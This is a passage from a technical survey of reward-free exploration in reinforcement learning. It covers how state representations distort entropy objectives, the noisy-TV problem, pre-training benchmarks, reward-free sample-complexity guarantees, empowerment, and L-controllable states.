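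### Stretching a feature

Let X be a continuous state drawn from the agent's visits, and let f be a smooth one-to-one way of re-describing it with the same number of variables. Then

h(f(X)) = h(X) + E log |det J(X)|,

where h is the entropy of a continuous density and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The factor |det J| is how much f enlarges a small volume around the state. If f doubles the volume of a region, the same probability fills twice the space, so the density halves and −log density rises by log 2.

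For example, suppose a camera watches a robot that can stand anywhere from 1 to 10 metres away. If an agent controls the robot to maximize the entropy of the distance, the robot spends equal time in each of the nine metres, so it spends 11% of its time in the nearest one. The agent could instead maximize the entropy of the robot's apparent size in the image, which is proportional to 1/distance. Apparent size changes quickly when the robot is close and hardly at all when it is far away, so covering the possible sizes evenly keeps the robot in the nearest metre 56% of the time.

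A change of units adds the same amount to every policy's entropy, so exact entropy still ranks the policies as before. But it can change the ranking under the nearest-neighbour rewards used in practice. Suppose a robot can move its body or turn its arm, and either change puts it at distance 1 from the nearest stored state. Both earn log(1 + 1) = 0.69. If the designer measures the arm's angle in a unit that makes its values ten times larger, turning the arm earns log(1 + 10) = 2.40 while moving still earns 0.69, which gives the agent a reason to stay in place and turn its arm.

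Action entropy has a similar problem. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) finds that the choice of coordinates for PPO's entropy bonus has a measurable geometric effect.

### A room with a coloured light

With discrete states, splitting one state into several has much the same effect as stretching. Suppose an agent starts each run by choosing one of two separate rooms, each with four cells, and can cover that room's cells evenly. One room has a light that takes one of ten colours at random at every step.

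If colour counts as part of the state, the lit room has 40 states and the dark room has 4. The agent maximizes state entropy by dividing its time in proportion to these numbers, so it spends 40/44, or 91%, of its time in the lit room. If colour doesn't count, it divides its time equally between the two rooms.

The chain rule gives the size of the distortion. If w is the share of time in the lit room,

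H(cell, colour) = H(cell) + w log 10.

The light therefore acts like a reward of 2.30 nats for every step in that room, although the agent can't influence the colour and the colour doesn't help it reach new positions. Measured in cells alone, the 91% policy's coverage is equivalent to visiting 5.4 of the 8 cells evenly.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because an agent that seeks novelty may stay forever in front of a television showing random images. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested it on three gridworld tasks in which an agent had to get through rooms, doors and obstacles without any task reward. Every method used the same learned world model and differed only in its intrinsic reward, with five runs each. On the hardest maze, APT's state-entropy reward led to about twice as many successes as their own method. When they added a random distractor that responded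 to the agent's actions, APT's successes fell to nearly zero on all three tasks. The two methods that kept succeeding reward disagreement among several learned models of the environment. Such models eventually agree about pure noise, since the best any of them can do is predict its average. In a button-pressing puzzle, the distractor reduced APT's coverage only moderately.

Noise that is equally present everywhere can ruin an estimate of entropy, even though in theory it adds the same constant to every policy's entropy and so doesn't change how policies rank. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a little random noise to every observation in a gridworld, so that no two observations were identical. A method that relied on counting visits within an episode had performed well without the noise but failed completely with it.

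A better encoding doesn't always stop an agent from preferring randomness. In the three-state world of Viteri and colleagues, the entropy-maximizing agent prefers a random move to an informative one. Chance determines the state itself, so there is no irrelevant feature to delete.

### Similarity by degrees

Colour needn't count either fully or not at all. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Entropic Exploration*, use a version of entropy that depends on a similarity function k(x, x′), which is 1 for identical states and 0 for states with nothing in common:

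H_k = −E log p_k(x), where p_k(x) = E k(x, x′).

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the agent's visits, so p_k(x) is the average similarity of x to a visited state. If k is 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise, the formula gives ordinary entropy.

In the room with the light, if two states with the same cell but different colours have similarity s, and states in different cells have similarity 0, then the ten colours count as 1/(0.1 + 0.9s) colours. At s = 0 they count as ten, and the agent spends 91% of its time in the lit room. That share falls to 65% at s = 0.5, where they count as 1.8 colours, and to 50% at s = 1, where they count as one.

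Guo and colleagues show why learning the similarity function k by maximizing the same entropy goes wrong. An encoder that can stretch crowded regions and squeeze sparse ones can make any set of visits look even, so entropy rises without any exploration. In their test on samples from a distribution with two peaks, a fixed similarity function recovered both peaks, but a learned one produced a flat line.

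The encoder therefore needs some other source of information about which states are alike. Guo and colleagues use time, adding a penalty that keeps the features of consecutive states close together. They tested it in a two-room gridworld that the agent saw as an image, with and without a square whose colour was picked at random from 65,536 options at each step. With the penalty, the agent learned equally well in both versions. Without it, the agent in the noisy version did no better than random actions, and its features mostly encoded the noise.

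The strength of this penalty also sets how fine the encoding is, which changed where the agent went. With a fine encoding, the agent covered each room almost evenly. With a medium one, it favoured the edges, because the encoding separated opposite walls but barely distinguished the cells in the middle. With a coarse one, it had no incentive to leave a single path.

### What different encoders leave out

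Hand-chosen coordinates are the most transparent option. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that designers seldom want to explore the full state space, and instead choose a transformation of it that they care about. For example, in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), Mohamed, Ji and colleagues ran one version of their method on the full state and another on just the position of a robot's torso, or of a cube that a robot arm had to move. If the designer includes the robot's position but not the cube's, the agent has no reason to touch the cube. The approach also requires meaningful variables, which Liu and Abbeel note aren't available when the agent sees only pixels.

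A random projection, such as RE3's untrained network, isn't trained to ignore anything, so it keeps whatever its architecture passes through. This makes it vulnerable to a large flickering background and likely to miss a small key.

APT's contrastive encoder learns to ignore small shifts and altered colours. The agent could therefore ignore the coloured light, but also a lamp whose colour shows whether a door is locked. The encoder's training also favours keeping information about a television picture, because that information helps distinguish one image from another.

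ProtoRL's prototypes work somewhat differently because the encoder learns to predict which cluster the next image belongs to. A slowly moving shadow helps with this prediction, but noise that changes completely at every step does not. The encoder also needs varied data to learn good features, while the agent needs good features to collect that data, which Yarats and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem.

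Another approach keeps only what the agent's actions affect. In inverse dynamics, an encoder learns features that let a second network identify the action that led from one state to the next. A light that changes by itself doesn't help identify the action, so the encoder can drop it. This approach fails when the agent can control the distractor, such as a television with a remote control. In the tests by Joseph and colleagues, a curiosity method with such features also fell to nearly zero successes on all three gridworld tasks, because the distractor depended on the agent's actions.

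The features may also leave out too much. In a long corridor where the agent can step left, step right or wait, its positions modulo 3 before and after a step are enough to identify the action. An encoder could therefore label the cells 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. An agent moving among three neighbouring cells would appear to have covered the whole corridor. Jiang and colleagues saw a related problem in a spiral maze, using 100 recorded runs of 50 steps. The distance between two cells' inverse-dynamics features didn't increase smoothly with the length of the path between them.

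### Distance measured in steps

Temporal-distance features place two states far apart if it takes many steps to get from one to the other. METRA, a method from 2024, uses them to train skills that each take the agent as far as possible in some direction of the feature space. In *TLDR*, Bae, Park and Lee (2024) found that METRA works well for a simple running robot but leaves much of a complex maze unexplored, because it tends to return to the farthest states it has already reached.

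TLDR trains an encoder to spread states as widely as possible while keeping consecutive states at most 1 apart on average. It then uses these features to compute a nearest-neighbour entropy reward like APT's. TLDR changes the representation because a rarely visited state isn't necessarily hard to reach. For instance, a robot arm can always find another unusual set of joint angles, but it might learn more by moving an object.

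If distance is the smallest possible number of steps between two states, any colour of the light is one step from any other. The light can then add about one step to a distance, while a corridor of 100 cells can add 99.

Jiang and colleagues instead define distance by probabilities. The distance from x to y is log(p(y|y)/p(y|x)), where p(y|x) is the discounted share of future time, including the present, that the agent spends in y starting from x. They argue that this distance resists noise because it doesn't depend on how states look. But the definition doesn't guarantee resistance to noise when it is applied to exact states. Suppose the agent stands still under the light and γ = 0.99. With ten colours, two states that differ only in colour are 0.10 apart, the same distance as between places about ten steps apart on a straight path that the agent never retraces. With 65,536 colours, they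 are 6.5 apart, which corresponds to about 650 steps.

The robustness comes from training the encoder to distinguish states that follow a given state from states elsewhere in the data. Mohamed and colleagues point out that noise drawn afresh at each step doesn't help with this task, so the encoder discards it. Their method rewards actions whose later states the encoder predicts poorly, and it performed equally well with and without a noisy TV.

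A visible clock would cause the opposite problem. Its reading helps predict later states, so the encoder would probably keep it, and a robot standing still would then seem to travel further every minute.

Learned distances can also be inaccurate. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) compares them with the number of steps between states in recorded runs. The rank correlation was 0.80 in a two-room world, 0.51 for a simple robot arm and only 0.22 for a task in which a robot handles a cube. Recorded runs don't always take the shortest route, so some mismatch is expected, but an agent relying on the cube features would judge poorly which states are hard to reach.

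### The same bonus with different encoders

In 2021, Seo and colleagues tested the effect of the encoder by keeping the same entropy bonus and changing only the features, using simulated robots that learned tasks from images. They compared a random encoder, a contrastive one, one trained by inverse dynamics and one trained in advance on ordinary photographs. Over five runs per task, agents with the random encoder generally learned fastest. Seo and colleagues attribute its lead over the contrastive and inverse-dynamics encoders to its stability, since those two kept changing during training. The photograph-trained encoder was also fixed, but photographs look very different from the simulations.

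Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025, also with five runs per setting. Their bonus was the distance to the nearest state visited earlier in the episode. It rewards isolated states, as an entropy bonus does, but doesn't estimate entropy. In a task with one key and one door, temporal distances, inverse-dynamics features and features trained to recognize real transitions worked about equally well. In a maze with more objects, temporal distances did clearly better. They also did best when noise covered every observation, although two methods with other learned features still did reasonably well.

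Random features performed best in the 2021 comparison and temporal distances in the 2025 one, but neither comparison included the other's winner. The tasks also differed. The simulated robot tasks had no deliberate distractions, so an encoder that can't filter noise was not at a disadvantage.

Bae and colleagues come closest to testing an entropy reward on temporal features against the original APT. Their method, TLDR, covered more ground than APT in all six environments where the agents received the state directly, including two large mazes. However, the two methods differ in more than the encoder, because TLDR first travels to a distant goal and explores from there. When Bae and colleagues replaced only TLDR's exploration method, coverage fell in both environments they tested. With images as input, TLDR still explored widely with a four-legged robot but learned more slowly than METRA.

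### Is any representation neutral?

Using raw observations is also a choice of representation, and it gives a large moving shadow more weight than a small key. There are also too many possible images for any agent to visit them all, as Yarats and colleagues observe.

By the change-of-variables formula, any policy on a line segment whose visits have positive density everywhere, however uneven, has perfectly even visits under some representation. One such representation describes each position x by the share of visits that fall at or below x. "Even coverage" therefore rules out none of these policies until someone fixes a representation. The set of states that the agent visits, however, stays the same under every one-to-one change of representation.

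Temporal distance is arguably the most neutral measure, because renaming states doesn't change how many steps separate them. But the designer still has to decide whether the state includes the clock and the light. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the distances also depend on the policy that collected the data.

A common answer is that a representation should suit the tasks the agent may face later. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) applies this standard to state encoders, whose features should support good policies for as wide a range of rewards as possible. This makes the choice of representation easier to defend, but it reintroduces some of the task knowledge that reward-free exploration was meant to avoid.

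The two rooms show how much a wrong guess about later tasks can reduce the useful data. If later tasks ignore colour but the agent counted it, each dark cell gets 2.3% of the visits instead of 12.5%, or 5.5 times less data. If later tasks depend on colour but the agent ignored it, each combination of cell and colour in the lit room gets 1.25% instead of 2.3%, or only 1.8 times less. Ignoring colour is the safer mistake here because the light changes colour on its own. If the colour changed only when the agent pressed a switch, an agent that ignored colour would have no incentive to press it, and might collect no data on nine of the ten colours.

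## Does broad coverage prepare an agent for tasks it has not seen?

Broad coverage could help with a later task in two ways. The recorded data could be enough to work out a good policy for any reward without returning to the environment. The trained policy could also be a good starting point, because an agent that goes everywhere soon finds whatever earns reward. *SEMDICE* relies on the second argument.

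### A guarantee for any later reward

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues made the first argument precise in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes of L steps without a reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and must find a policy whose expected total reward is within about ε of the best. It can use only the data recorded during exploration, which must work for every reward function, even one chosen by an adversary.

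Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't gather enough data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. With S states, they set δ = ε/(2SL²) and ignore the states that are not δ-significant. At each of the L steps, any policy is in an insignificant state with probability at most Sδ, and a mistake there reduces the return by at most L. The total loss is therefore at most L · Sδ · L = ε/2.

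Their method then explores in three steps:

1. For each state and time step, reward the agent only for being in that state at that step, and train it with an existing algorithm. If the state is significant, the resulting policies reach it on average at least half as often as the best policy would.
2. Make these policies choose a random action when they reach their target.
3. Collect data by repeatedly picking one of all these policies at random and running it for an episode.

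With A actions, no policy takes an action in a significant state more than 2SAL times as often as that action occurs there in the data. The factor of 2 comes from reaching the target half as often as possible, A from choosing the action at random, and SL from the number of targets.

This is enough because uneven coverage only increases the amount of data needed. With N episodes, the squared error in predicting the value of the next state is on the order of L²S/N, averaged over the data. For any other policy, the average over significant states is at most 2SAL times larger. Taking the square root and adding up L steps gives an error in total reward on the order of √(L⁵S²A/N), so about L⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough. (The full bound also has logarithmic factors and a term S⁴AL⁷/ε, which matters less when ε is small.)

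Jin and colleagues prove that preparing for every reward takes a number of episodes that grows at least as S²A/ε², whatever the method. If the agent knows the reward in advance, the number grows only as SA/ε², which is smaller by a factor of S. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that the power of L in the bound for Jin and colleagues' algorithm can be improved, because the algorithm learns to reach only one state at a time.

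### How this differs from maximizing entropy

A policy with nearly maximum entropy can still miss a state that matters for a later task, and a policy with low entropy can gather useful data about every state. Suppose an agent starts each episode by choosing one of 100 rooms. It spends 90% of its episodes in one room and divides the rest equally among the others. Its entropy over rooms is 0.78 nats, equivalent to dividing its episodes evenly among 2.2 rooms. Its data can still support a task in any room, but it needs about ten times as many episodes as it would with even coverage.

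Jin and colleagues compare their method with that of Hazan and colleagues, but they analyse the version that maximizes the average of log d(s). This is the same as minimizing KL(uniform‖d), the measure that heavily penalizes missed states. At the exact optimum, every achievable distribution d′ satisfies

Σ d′(s)/d(s) ≤ S,

so no policy visits any state more than S times as often as the optimal one. For entropy, the same argument gives only d′(s) log(1/d(s)) ≤ log S. If there are 100 states and the agent can spend at most a tenth of its time in one of them, this guarantees that state a share of just 10⁻²⁰.

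Approximately maximizing the average of log d(s) also gives good coverage if the error is on the order of 1/S. Under the bound of Hazan and colleagues, reaching that accuracy takes a number of samples that grows as S⁵, though Jin and colleagues don't claim that so many are necessary.

### Starting a task from a pre-trained policy

These guarantees apply to small environments with countable states. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) tested pre-training on simulated robots with the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which has twelve tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. An agent trains for up to two million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps with one. It solves a task if it matches the score that the underlying algorithm reaches after two million steps of training on that task.

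The comparison covered eight methods, all built on the same underlying algorithm, with ten runs per task. APT and ProtoRL maximize state entropy. Three other methods reward what the agent can't yet predict: ICM uses errors in predicting the next observation, RND uses errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, and Disagreement uses differences between several learned models. The remaining three train a set of distinct skills.

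The best methods reached 40–70% of the target score. When agents received the robot's state directly, APT and ProtoRL performed best, but training from scratch was competitive with most methods. In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance stayed flat or fell as pre-training continued.

The entropy methods did worse from images. These are mean scores on four of the tasks after two million steps of pre-training:

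| Task | No pre-training | ICM | Disagreement | RND | APT | ProtoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 141 | 274 | 424 | 321 | 35 | 297 |
| Walker, run | 41 | 98 | 154 | 133 | 25 | 87 |
| Four-legged, walk | 151 | 231 | 145 | 294 | 122 | 138 |
| Four-legged, run | 156 | 249 | 143 | 284 | 121 | 137 |

APT scored lower than training from scratch on all eight walking-robot tasks. ProtoRL helped on all four walker tasks but none of the four-legged ones. Laskin and colleagues say ICM performs best from images, but in their results Disagreement or RND beat it on each of these eight tasks.

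APT's failure probably had more to do with its features than with its entropy reward, since it was among the best methods when it received the state directly. The benchmark's version also learned features by predicting transitions and actions, instead of using Liu and Abbeel's contrastive encoder.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal scores on the image version of the benchmark, which had been unsolved. It also warned that the environment hardly changes between pre-training and the task, which makes the benchmark easier for agents that learn a model of the environment.

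In 2025, *SEMDICE* reported the most efficient adaptation to new tasks among pre-training methods that maximize state entropy. APT and ProtoRL spread out stored experience, whereas SEMDICE learns a weight for each stored state-action pair so that the weighted data match the visits of a single high-entropy policy. It then trains a policy to reproduce those weights. The result supports maximizing the entropy of a single policy's state visits, but it doesn't show that entropy is a better objective than prediction error.

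### Reusing the exploration data

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) uses a procedure called ExORL to test the value of exploration data. An agent first explores without a reward, usually for a million steps. The researchers then label every recorded step with a task's reward and train a new agent on the labelled data alone. They compared data collected by the eight URLB methods and by random actions, with ten runs per result.

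One experiment on the walker compared data from ProtoRL with data from an agent that had learned to stand. Agents trained on the ProtoRL data scored 106% higher on average across standing, walking, running and flipping. The standing agent's data worked well only for standing.

The choice of exploration method mattered less. On the walker's standing, walking and running tasks, data from ICM, ProtoRL and a skill-based method called APS gave similar results, all much better than data from random actions. But with the robot arm, random actions gave better results than any exploration method. Those methods moved the arm outside the workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position. Wider coverage can therefore leave less data about the states that matter for a task.

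In tests on the walker and a running robot, a mix of the two kinds of data with 25% exploratory data was nearly as good for new tasks as a dataset with 100%. This fits the theory of Jin and colleagues, in which diluting useful data by a constant factor only increases the amount needed.

More data helped every method, but gains on the walker's running task were levelling off at ten million steps, when performance was still below optimal. Yarats and colleagues conclude that exploration methods still have room to improve.

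Recent work often uses ExORL data for zero-shot reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent to act on a new reward without further training. One approach learns how often the agent will visit each state if it takes a given action now and then follows a given policy. The action's value is then the sum of each state's expected visits multiplied by its new reward. The "forward-backward" method compresses the visits into two sets of learned features, so that a few examples labeled with rewards are enough to select a policy.

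Good coverage doesn't guarantee that this works. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues trained the standard version on data from RND and found that it predicted negative numbers of future visits, which are impossible. This happened partly because the learner overestimated the value of actions missing from the data. Their method, BREEZE, keeps its choices close to the recorded actions, uses more expressive networks, and achieved the best or nearly the best results on ExORL. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that methods based on future visits generalize well when given states but have limited success when given images.

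These newer results mostly compare ways to learn from a fixed dataset, so they provide little evidence about which exploration objective is best. For example, *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) trains all its methods on RND data in its ExORL tests. RND data may also be hard to collect outside a simulator. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that running RND in a real setting could be costly, slow or dangerous.

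### Comparing policies by the evidence they collect

Coverage helps with later tasks partly because it reveals how the environment works. Viteri and colleagues measure this directly. Their agent is given the set of possible worlds, each being one way the environment could respond to actions, but doesn't know which is real.

Running a policy produces a history of actions and observations. Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether a decoder could turn the history from one into a realistic history from the other. The decoder may use random numbers, but it isn't told which world is real, so it must apply the same rule in every world. For example, if a screen shows the results of fair coin flips, a decoder can generate equivalent results itself, so watching the screen provides no evidence about the world.

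For a history from policy π and a target history from policy ρ, the error is

δ = min over decoders, max over worlds, of TV(decoded history, target history),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for a target history of any length, δ can be brought as close to zero as desired by running π for long enough. If the reverse isn't true, π strictly dominates ρ. A policy that explores at least as well as every other policy is completely exploring.

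The error also limits how much payoff a later decision can lose. If someone uses the history to choose among options with payoffs between 0 and 1, using the decoded history instead of the target history lowers the best expected payoff by at most δ.

### The test that an entropy-maximizing policy skips

In the three-state example, the agent begins in a start state in one of two possible worlds and can choose "test" or "random". "Test" leads to state 0 in world 0 and to state 1 in world 1, so it reveals which world the agent is in. "Random" leads to state 0 or state 1 with probability 1/2 each in both worlds. The agent can never leave the state it reaches.

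If the agent chooses "test" with probability p, then in world 0 its discounted shares of time are

- 1 − γ in the start state;
- γ(1 + p)/2 in state 0;
- γ(1 − p)/2 in state 1.

In world 1, the last two are swapped. The entropy is highest when they are equal, which requires p = 0. With γ = 0.9, always choosing "random" gives 0.95 nats, while always choosing "test" gives 0.33.

The entropy-maximizing policy therefore produces the same distribution of histories in both worlds. A decoder can only guess the test result, so δ = 1/2 no matter how long the agent explores. An agent that runs the test learns which world it is in, and a decoder can still imitate "random" by flipping a coin, so testing strictly dominates maximizing entropy.

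Rewarding the entropy of state-action pairs would only partly solve the problem. The best policy would run the test about 17% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 3% at γ = 0.99, because the first choice has less weight as γ approaches 1.

This result is about a single run of the final policy. Viteri and colleagues point out that the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues can reset the environment repeatedly during training. It tries each action many times to learn the transitions, so its training data would include the test result even though its final policy never runs the test. Keeping the training data, as in ExORL, may therefore preserve evidence that running the final policy can't collect.

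### Other intrinsic rewards

Most of the other examples use a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine. Doing so reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. If the agent skips the inspection, the display stays on and shows partly random digits and colours that respond to the agent's button presses in a known way. The agent can hear the alarm in either case.

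Only inspection provides evidence that a decoder couldn't generate itself, but several intrinsic rewards favour the display. In the results below, the error is for reproducing the revealing observation that the agent could have chosen to make:

| Objective | What its best policies do | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus over at least 64 steps | Skip inspection | 1/2 |
| Discounted surprise at observations | Skip inspection | 1/2 |
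| Empowerment, discounted or averaged | Skip inspection | 1/2 |
| Discounted state entropy | Skip the test | 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy principle | Take the revealing action a third of the time | 1/3 |
| DIAYN, which trains distinguishable skills | Take the revealing action at most half the time | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Discounted information gain | Inspect | 0 |

The examples differ, so we can't use the errors to rank the objectives. The count bonus fails because the display produces more varied observations, while empowerment fails because the agent can control a digit on the display.

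Rewarding changes in belief can also fail. In another example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while a second reveals only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible worlds, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 3 in total, so the agent chooses the second and learns less. Information gain ranks the actions correctly because it rewards the first with four bits and the second with three.

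### When an intrinsic reward leads to good exploration

Viteri and colleagues prove that total undiscounted information gain is always higher for a policy that explores strictly better, if the set of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each a positive probability. The same holds for any reward whose total is the expected increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. This total depends only on the initial and final beliefs, so an agent can't earn more by learning in small steps.

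With infinitely many worlds, the result can fail. An agent that skips the inspection becomes more certain that the alarm will never ring as the silence continues. Its total information gain approaches two bits, the same as if it had inspected. But the alarm could still ring after any finite period of silence, so the worst-case error stays at 1/2. Discounted information gain is higher for an agent that inspects, because inspection provides the information sooner.

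They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted average of a policy's errors in reproducing an infinite list of experiments, chosen so that the list approximates every finite experiment. A policy that explores strictly better always scores higher. However, no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy, even in some settings with only two worlds, because doing so would solve the halting problem. And if an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, no policy explores completely, so even the highest-scoring policy is a compromise.

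In a small planning study, Viteri and colleagues chose three-step policies for 22 sets of four or eight worlds, then tested how well the resulting histories could reproduce four-step experiments. They chose some policies to minimize the average error in reproducing three-step experiments, and others to maximize a belief-based reward called Brier gain. The error-minimizing policies had a lower worst-case error in 18 sets, the same in two, and a higher one in two. Viteri and colleagues don't claim a general advantage, because an earlier benchmark had shown no wins over Brier gain and they designed the new comparison after inspecting the cases.

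## Is a state that has been visited a state the agent can reach at will?

An agent stands in a hall with a button and a dial. The button sends it to one of 100 rooms at random. The dial has ten settings, one for each of ten other rooms. If the agent always presses the button, it enters all 100 rooms equally often, and the entropy of the room it enters is log 100 = 4.61 nats. If it always turns the dial to a random setting, the entropy is only log 10 = 2.30 nats.

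A coverage objective therefore favours the button. But an agent that needs a tool from a particular room is better off with the dial, which lets it choose the room. Control is the ability to reach a chosen state reliably, and a single press of the button doesn't provide that, however many rooms the agent has already visited that way.

### Subtracting what chance decides

Empowerment measures control by subtracting the part of the entropy that the agent doesn't choose. For an action A and the state S′ that follows it, empowerment is the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of

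H(S′) − H(S′|A),

where H(S′|A) is the average entropy of S′ when the action is known. This difference is the mutual information between action and outcome, which Aubret and colleagues describe as the decrease in one variable's disorder that the other brings. For the button, H(S′|A) is the full 4.61 nats, so nothing remains. For the dial, the setting determines the room, so H(S′|A) is zero and all 2.30 nats remain.

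An agent that maximizes the entropy of S′ maximizes the first term alone. When both devices are available, the two objectives lead to different choices:

| What the agent does | State entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always press the button | 4.61 | 0 |
| Turn the dial to a random setting | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Use both to maximize state entropy | 4.70 | 0.51 |
| Use both to maximize mutual information | 2.82 | 2.40 |

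The entropy-maximizing agent uses each device in proportion to the number of rooms behind it, so it presses the button ten times out of eleven. The agent that maximizes mutual information treats the button as an eleventh setting, whose outcome is "one of the random rooms", and presses it one time in eleven.

In a deterministic environment, H(S′|A) is zero, so the maximum of either quantity is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach with one action. The same holds for sequences of n actions and the states they lead to.

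Even there, the two objectives can produce opposite behaviour, because an agent that seeks empowerment moves to states where it has many options and doesn't have to use them. Suppose the cart in the nine-room building can wait in any room. From the hub, one move gives it a choice of nine rooms, or 2.20 nats. From a leaf it can only stay or return, which gives 0.69. A cart that maximizes one-move empowerment therefore drives to the hub and waits there forever, with a state entropy of zero. (Over two moves, it can reach all nine rooms from anywhere, so it has no reason to prefer the hub.)

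One-step empowerment can also understate control. If the dial works only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in the hall, the agent's empowerment over one turn halves, to 1.15 nats. But the agent can keep turning the dial until it works, so it can reach whichever of the ten rooms it chooses in two turns on average.

### Learning skills and goals

Several deep-learning methods pursue a similar quantity. At the start of each run, the agent draws a code Z, called a skill, and its policy depends on Z throughout the run. The objective is

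I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z),

where S is a state the agent visits. The first term rewards coverage, and the second penalizes skills that lead to unpredictable states. If every skill presses the button, the two terms cancel. If each of ten skills uses its own dial setting, the result is 2.30 nats.

*Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced DIAYN, which uses the symmetry of mutual information to rewrite I(S;Z) as H(Z) − H(Z|S). The agent draws skills with equal probability from a fixed list, so H(Z) is constant. A classifier learns to guess the skill from the state, and the reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the classifier's probability for the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing it. DIAYN therefore never estimates state entropy, and it stops rewarding further exploration early. In a corridor of 100 cells, ten skills that each stand still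 in a different cell earn the maximum reward of log 10 while 90 cells remain unvisited.

CIC (contrastive intrinsic control; Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the other form of the objective. It estimates the first term with nearest neighbours, using pairs of consecutive states instead of single states. A contrastive network learns features that match each pair with the skill that produced it, but the agent's reward is only the entropy of these features. The term that penalizes unpredictable outcomes affects the agent only through the features, so CIC is closer to a coverage method than you would expect from the formula.

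Skew-Fit, from Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), replaces the skill with a goal state G and maximizes H(G) − H(G|S). It raises H(G) by drawing goals from the states visited so far, with extra weight on rare ones, so that the goals become more evenly spread. It lowers H(G|S) by training the policy to reach whichever goal it is given.

Evenly spread goals work well only if the agent can learn to reach them. If the goals are spread evenly over all 110 rooms, most are behind the button, and the best the agent can do in one move is press it, which may not lead to the right room. The mutual information is then 0.51 nats, although 2.40 is possible. *Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses the related problem that policies trained this way are good at reaching states the agent has visited often but may struggle with others. Its method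 groups states that the current policy can easily travel between, sends the agent to the edge of a group, and explores from there. The method trained goal-reaching policies more efficiently than those it was compared with.

### Reaching a state within L expected steps

None of these methods guarantees that the agent can reach a given state. *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs* (Lim and Auer, 2012) proposed a setting in which such guarantees are possible. The agent receives no reward and is judged by how much exploration it needs to learn to navigate.

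A state is L-controllable if some policy reaches it from the start within L steps on average. The designer chooses L, which here is a radius, not the length of an episode. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) uses "controllable" instead of "reachable" because a state is reachable if some policy has any chance of getting there. The agent also has a reset action that returns it to the start from any state in one step.

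The radius determines how much luck counts as control. To reach one particular room behind the button, the agent presses the button, resets if it lands in the wrong room, and tries again. The expected number of steps E satisfies

E = 1 + 0.99(1 + E),

so E = 199. Each of the 100 rooms is therefore 199-controllable, while the dial's rooms are 1-controllable. With L = 10, the agent controls the dial's ten rooms and none of the button's.

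An agent can also control a state without controlling the states on the way to it. If all 100 rooms have a door to the same courtyard, the agent reaches the courtyard in exactly two steps, whichever room it passes through. Tarbouriech and colleagues illustrate the definition with a similar case.

### Why finding every controllable state can be infeasible

Lim and Auer showed that discovering all L-controllable states can take a number of steps exponential in L or in the number of these states. Tarbouriech and colleagues explain that this is because the best route to an L-controllable state may pass through states that aren't L-controllable themselves.

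For example, suppose the agent leaves the start through a series of forks, and a coin flip sends it left or right at each one. After 20 flips it is in one of 2²⁰ rooms (about a million). Each room has ten doors. One leads to a courtyard and the other nine lead back to the start, and the right door differs from room to room. An agent that knows every right door reaches the courtyard in 21 steps, so the courtyard is 21-controllable. But to learn to reach it within 10% of that time, an agent has to find the right door in about 90% of the rooms, which means visiting more than 900,000 of them.

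Lim and Auer therefore ask only for the incrementally controllable states. The agent may use only states it already controls, and must reset as soon as it enters any other. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, prove that the following procedure produces exactly this set:

1. Begin with a set that contains only the starting state.
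2. Find every state that the agent can reach within L expected steps under this restriction, using the current set.
3. Make these states the new set, and repeat until it stops growing.

With L = 21, the first round adds the two positions after one coin flip, since the agent needs three steps on average to reach either. The next rounds add the four positions after two flips (nine steps) and the eight after three flips (21 steps). A position after four flips would take 45 steps, so the procedure stops with 15 states. The full set of 21-controllable states contains just one more, the courtyard, and leaving it out means the agent doesn't have to learn about a million rooms.

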